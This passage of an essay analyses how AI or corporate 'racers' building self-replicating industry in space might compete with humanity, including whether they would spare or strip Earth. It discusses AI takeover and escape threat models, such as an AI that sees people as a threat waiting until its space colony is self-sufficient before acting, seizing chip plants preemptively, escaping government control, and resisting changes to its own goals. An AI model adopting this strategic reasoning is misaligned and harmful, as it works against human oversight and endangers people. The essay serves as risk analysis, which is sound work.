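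Those 20 years are dangerous for a racer that stops building on Earth at eight doublings, because it has very little industry in space to fall back on. A rival that ignores the limit and doubles twice more will be four times as large, and can use its size to block launches or win a war. Faster growth shortens the wait but doesn't change the order of events. If everything doubles monthly, Earth reaches the limit after eight months and the crossover comes 20 months later.

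Outgrowing Earth's economy might not be enough to control Earth. Stone argues in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* that Earth's economy couldn't compete with a Dyson swarm and matters mainly as a way to win the contest in space or keep others out. But he adds that a much more intelligent AI on Earth might still defeat the swarm's owner. While that seemed possible, the owner would have reason to worry about what people on Earth were building, even if it no longer needed anything from them.

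### Does the pressure peak just before self-sufficiency?

Exports from Earth are worth most to a colony that can make almost everything itself. In the plan by Metzger and colleagues, each generation of machines makes more of its own electronics. If electronics stay at about five percent of the machines' mass, as in the first generation, the value of each imported tonne rises steeply:

| Generation | Share of electronics made on the Moon | New industry supported by one tonne of imports |
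|---|---|---|
| Third | 90% | 200 tonnes |
| Fourth | 95% | 400 tonnes |
| Fifth | 99% | 2,000 tonnes |
| Sixth | 100% | no imports needed |

Total imports can rise too. If the colony triples every year and each generation lasts two years, it grows ninefold per generation. Imports then grow 4.5-fold from the third generation to the fourth and 1.8-fold from the fourth to the fifth, before they stop.

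Whoever owns the chip plants on Earth therefore has the most bargaining power just before losing all of it. A rival that wants to stop the colony has a reason to impose an embargo now, because an embargo will soon be useless. The colony's owner can foresee this and might seize the plants first.

But the colony needs very little from Earth by then. A fifth-generation colony that adds 40,000 tonnes of machines has to import only 20 tonnes of electronics. Another 140 tonnes would let it grow from 40,000 tonnes to 320,000, so a racer could buy a stockpile in advance. There is also a limit to what sellers could charge. Metzger and colleagues expect the first lunar chips to be cruder than those from Earth but good enough, and a racer that faced an embargo could switch to them early and accept slower growth.

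Seizing a chip plant might also stop it from working, because the plant depends on specialised suppliers and skilled staff, many of them in other countries. A racer that attacked people at this stage would risk losing the last thing it needed from them. An AI that saw people as a threat would do better to wait until its colony was self-sufficient, so the danger it posed to them would be greatest after that point.

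The pressure on chip plants and launch sites probably peaks just before self-sufficiency, at least if the racers are already enemies. The pressure on land, power stations and the environment depends on how fast the racers are still building on Earth, and that building could continue until the crossover. People would lose much of their bargaining power at self-sufficiency, when most industry would still be on Earth.

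### What Earth is worth after the crossover

The case for fading is much better after the crossover. Suppose that a racer in space could take over all of Earth's industry for free and add it to its own. The exchange rate between size and time shows how big a head start this would be worth. With the numbers from the crossover example, the value of taking everything falls very quickly:

| Years from the start | Size of industry in space, compared with Earth's | Head start from taking all of Earth's industry |
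|---|---|---|
| 0 | a millionth | 20 years |
| 10 | a thousandth | 10 years |
| 20 | equal | 1 year |
| 27 | 100 times | 5 days |
| 30 | 1,000 times | 13 hours |
| 40 | a million times | 45 seconds |
| 50 | a billion times | 0.05 seconds |

The first rows overstate the gain, because much of what is on Earth would be useless in space. After 40 years, a racer that fought over Earth would lose more than it could capture if the fight delayed its growth by one minute. After 50 years, a gain of one part in a billion equals about a twentieth of a second of growth. Earth's sunlight is an even smaller share of the Sun's output, so the owner of a complete swarm would lose even less by leaving it alone.

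Earth is also an inconvenient place to get materials. *Physical and Orbital Data for the Planets* gives escape speeds of 11.2 kilometres per second for Earth, 5.0 for Mars and 4.3 for Mercury. The energy needed rises with the square of the speed, so lifting a kilogram off Earth takes about 63 megajoules, seven times as much as lifting it off Mercury. Lifting it off Ceres, the largest asteroid, takes several hundred times less energy than lifting it off Earth. A racer free to choose would start with asteroids and small planets.

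### Why a racer might take both

Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI could take the resources of both Earth and space, so it would need some reason to leave Earth alone. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, another part of the online supplement to their book, they compare people to chimpanzees. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, even though many humans care about them and hardly anyone wants them to die out. Humans already have plenty of territory, but they still cut down the forests where chimpanzees live.

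This is right about what an AI could eventually have, but in the middle of a race the scarce resource is machines, because there is far more unclaimed sunlight and rock than the racers can use. If building solar collectors near Mercury lets a racer grow faster than stripping a field on Earth, its machines are better used near Mercury. So even a racer that didn't care about people at all might leave most of Earth alone for a while.

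But this protection ends when the free sites in space run out. Because the last doubling is so large, racers could go from having plenty of free sites to having none within a single doubling time. Any resources they had left untouched on Earth would then be among the last unused material in the solar system.

Earth has about half of the inner solar system's rocky mass, although it receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. *Physical and Orbital Data for the Planets* lists the other inner planets at 0.055 (Mercury), 0.815 (Venus) and 0.11 (Mars) times Earth's mass. A racer that had used up those three planets could therefore double its supply of matter by taking Earth. If that let it double its industry, and its industry was still doubling once a year, Earth's matter would be worth a year's head start, compared with a twentieth of a second for Earth's sunlight.

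Whether this would tempt a racer depends on what it wants to build. A swarm of thin foil needs only about a tenth of the mass of Ceres, so a racer that wanted nothing else would have no use for a planet. One that wanted as much computer hardware as possible might need all the rock it could find. It could look further away, but lifting a kilogram out of Jupiter takes nearly 30 times as much energy as lifting it off Earth. The Sun contains thousands of times Earth's mass in elements heavier than helium, so Earth would become unimportant again to a racer that could extract them (star lifting).

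Taking Earth apart would also be slow. It would take at least 2.2 × 10³² joules, based on the mass and escape speed given by the University of Rochester. The Sun puts out that much energy in about a week, but getting rid of the heat would take far longer. With the surface at 2,000 kelvin, the job would take about 15,000 years, compared with 850 for Mercury. That might persuade a racer to leave Earth until last, but once the work began, people would die long before the surface got near 2,000 kelvin.

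A swarm could ruin Earth even if its owner never touched the planet. In the crossover example, industry in space takes about 57 years to reach one percent of the Sun's output, and by then it is some 200 billion times as large as Earth's. The swarm would block much of the sunlight reaching Earth only during the last few doublings after that. People would then be in danger because the racer hadn't designed the swarm with them in mind, even though it had practically nothing to gain by harming them.

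The heat from a swarm is as much of a problem as the shade. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) calculated that life on Earth could survive a swarm of solar panels only if the swarm was outside Earth's orbit. A complete swarm there would trap enough heat to warm Earth by 140 °C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters suggests a partial swarm at about twice Earth's distance from the Sun. It would generate four percent of the Sun's output and warm Earth by less than 3 °C, but it would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, roughly 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt.

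A swarm inside Earth's orbit might do better if it had a gap that let Earth's sunlight through, but the gap alone wouldn't be enough. Unless the owner beamed the energy out of the solar system, a complete swarm would eventually give off nearly everything it collected as heat. Earth would receive about as much energy from the swarm as from the sunlight coming through the gap. By the simple formula for waste heat, doubling the incoming energy would warm the planet by more than 50 °C. If the owner wanted to prevent this, it could point the swarm's radiators away from Earth, which would take a very small share of its resources.

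### Does competition leave Earth behind?

Racers might keep competing if they eventually head for the stars. In his 2008 essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson returns to the frontier from his earlier model of interstellar colonisation and considers what happens behind it. He imagines a time a million years from now, when technology has stopped improving and everyone has much the same machines.

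If every colonist behaved like those at the front, who don't care what happens to a place after they leave, the region behind the frontier would contain wrecked seeds and abandoned colonies. Competition would move away, but only after using up the best resources and those easiest to take.

Hanson expects these regions to fill again, because colonists who stayed at even a few sites could develop them and resettle the surrounding area fairly quickly. Newcomers would find it hard to remove them, because he assumes that conquering even a moderately developed site takes more resources than the site is worth. Who ends up with the region depends mostly on which of the earliest colonists chose to stay. Colonists who have fallen behind the frontier but still hope to catch up have to settle for poorer sites and use more resources to watch, defend and fight over them.

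Earth would be behind every frontier, so people could benefit from Hanson's defensive advantage if they still held the planet when the racers left. But the advantage comes from the distances between stars, so it wouldn't protect people from a racer already in the solar system. Hanson also assumes equal technology, which humans facing a far more advanced AI wouldn't have.

The essay also suggests that competition would stay near Earth for a long time. While industry around the Sun is growing or improving rapidly, anyone who leaves early risks being overrun by richer and more advanced rivals from home. Colonists become independent only after growth at home has slowed. By then, racers would have developed most of what is worth having in the solar system, possibly including Earth. Hanson estimates at least a five percent chance that his assumptions apply well to at least five percent of our descendants.

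The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) that as machines spread, less and less of their territory is undeveloped frontier, so they have to go back to competing by making better use of the matter they already have. Geometry supports this. If a frontier moves outward at a constant speed in every direction, the volume behind it grows with the cube of time. That volume grows by three percent a year after a century, but by only 0.03 percent a year after 10,000 years. A racer that wanted to grow faster would have to improve what it held or take something from a neighbour.

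In a 1995 interview, included in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec described a region of intense machine activity in space that expands back towards Earth, and said he didn't think humanity would last long. This is speculation, and he seems to have imagined machines competing without any agreements or property rights. Still, his reasoning fits the solar system better than Hanson's, because the solar system has a fixed supply of matter and sunlight. Once all of it had been claimed, racers could expand nearby only into each other's holdings and ours.

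### Giving AI industry a reason to leave

Some people would like to move AI industry off Earth before it competes seriously with humans. In extracts published as *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, the economics writer Noah Smith proposes developing space faster for this reason. Space is hostile to people but much less hostile to robots and computers, so humans and machines could use different places.

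*Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* makes a more ambitious prediction, that a superintelligent AI's economy would naturally become isolated from the human one until the two existed side by side with hardly any interaction. People might then feel as if superintelligence had never happened. But economies that don't trade can still compete for the same land. Humans hardly trade with chimpanzees, for example, but have still cleared forests where chimpanzees lived.

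Smith's proposal could shorten the dangerous wait for the crossover, and it doesn't rely on separation happening naturally. If governments helped racers start with a thousand times as much self-sufficient industry in space, the crossover in the example would come after 10 years instead of 20. Racers that moved their growth off Earth would also release less heat here and have less reason to fight over land and power stations.

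The drawback is that self-sufficiency would also come sooner. Until then, governments can threaten to withhold chips, electricity and permission to launch, so they would be paying to shorten the period in which those threats work. Moravec described one way this could go wrong in another passage collected by Elon University. A company sends a small colony of robots into space, where they build everything they need, including copies of themselves. The company then goes bankrupt, leaving nobody to supervise them. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" and expected competition to make it increasingly capable.

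Whether the proposal is a good idea therefore depends on who is leaving. It looks attractive if the racers are companies or AIs that would rather avoid a conflict and mostly need somewhere to put their factories. If an AI that governments don't trust is leaving, they would be giving up control over it in the hope that it never comes back. Orbital data centres would bring less of both the benefit and the risk, because they still depend on Earth.

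### Could an AI be content with little?

All this assumes that racers want as much as they can get. In *Noah Smith on AI existential risk*, Smith suggests that an AI able to rewrite its own goals might make itself content. It could reach what economists call a bliss point, where having more of anything would make it no happier, and then have no use for endless energy or land. He thinks developers might even give fairly capable AIs this ability on purpose. He also points out that as human societies have become richer, their consumption has shifted from goods to services.

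That shift hasn't made humanity as a whole use less, since world energy use is still rising. An AI might also refuse to change its goals in this way, because the change would be a failure by its present standards. For example, an AI that wanted to cure diseases would not cure any by making itself happy about them.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would stay content even if some of its goals were easy to satisfy. In *Can the AI be satisfied*, they compare such goals to a person's need for oxygen, which stops mattering once there is enough to breathe. People still want other things, and one unlimited goal makes the whole set unlimited. Even an AI that only wanted to paint one car red could spend extra energy on checking that the car was really red, and on defences to stop anyone from ever painting it blue. Smith's contented AI might likewise want to make sure that nobody could ever disturb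 it.

This argument is convincing for an AI that pursues every goal as far as possible, however small the benefit. An AI that stopped at "red enough" would be different, and it may be possible to build one. But such an AI would help people only if the other racers stopped too. If nine out of ten AIs stopped at a single power station each, the tenth would face less competition for everything else.

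Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even an AI that wanted only a few solar systems would have to start on Earth, and the simplest way to start might make the planet uninhabitable. The AI could get everything it wanted without killing anyone, but if it didn't care about people, it might not make the effort to spare them.

Nothing a racer finds in space later can undo those deaths. Some of the damage to the planet could heal after industry moved away. Waste heat stops when the machines stop, and the climate would then gradually cool. Carbon dioxide from a few years of burning coal would stay in the air for centuries, unless somebody used the new industry to remove it. Metzger and colleagues hope that industry in space will eventually help to clean up Earth and supply it with energy. That would help the people alive when the race begins only if farming kept working through the roughly 20 years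 before the crossover. If farming failed, the world's grain stocks would last only a few months.
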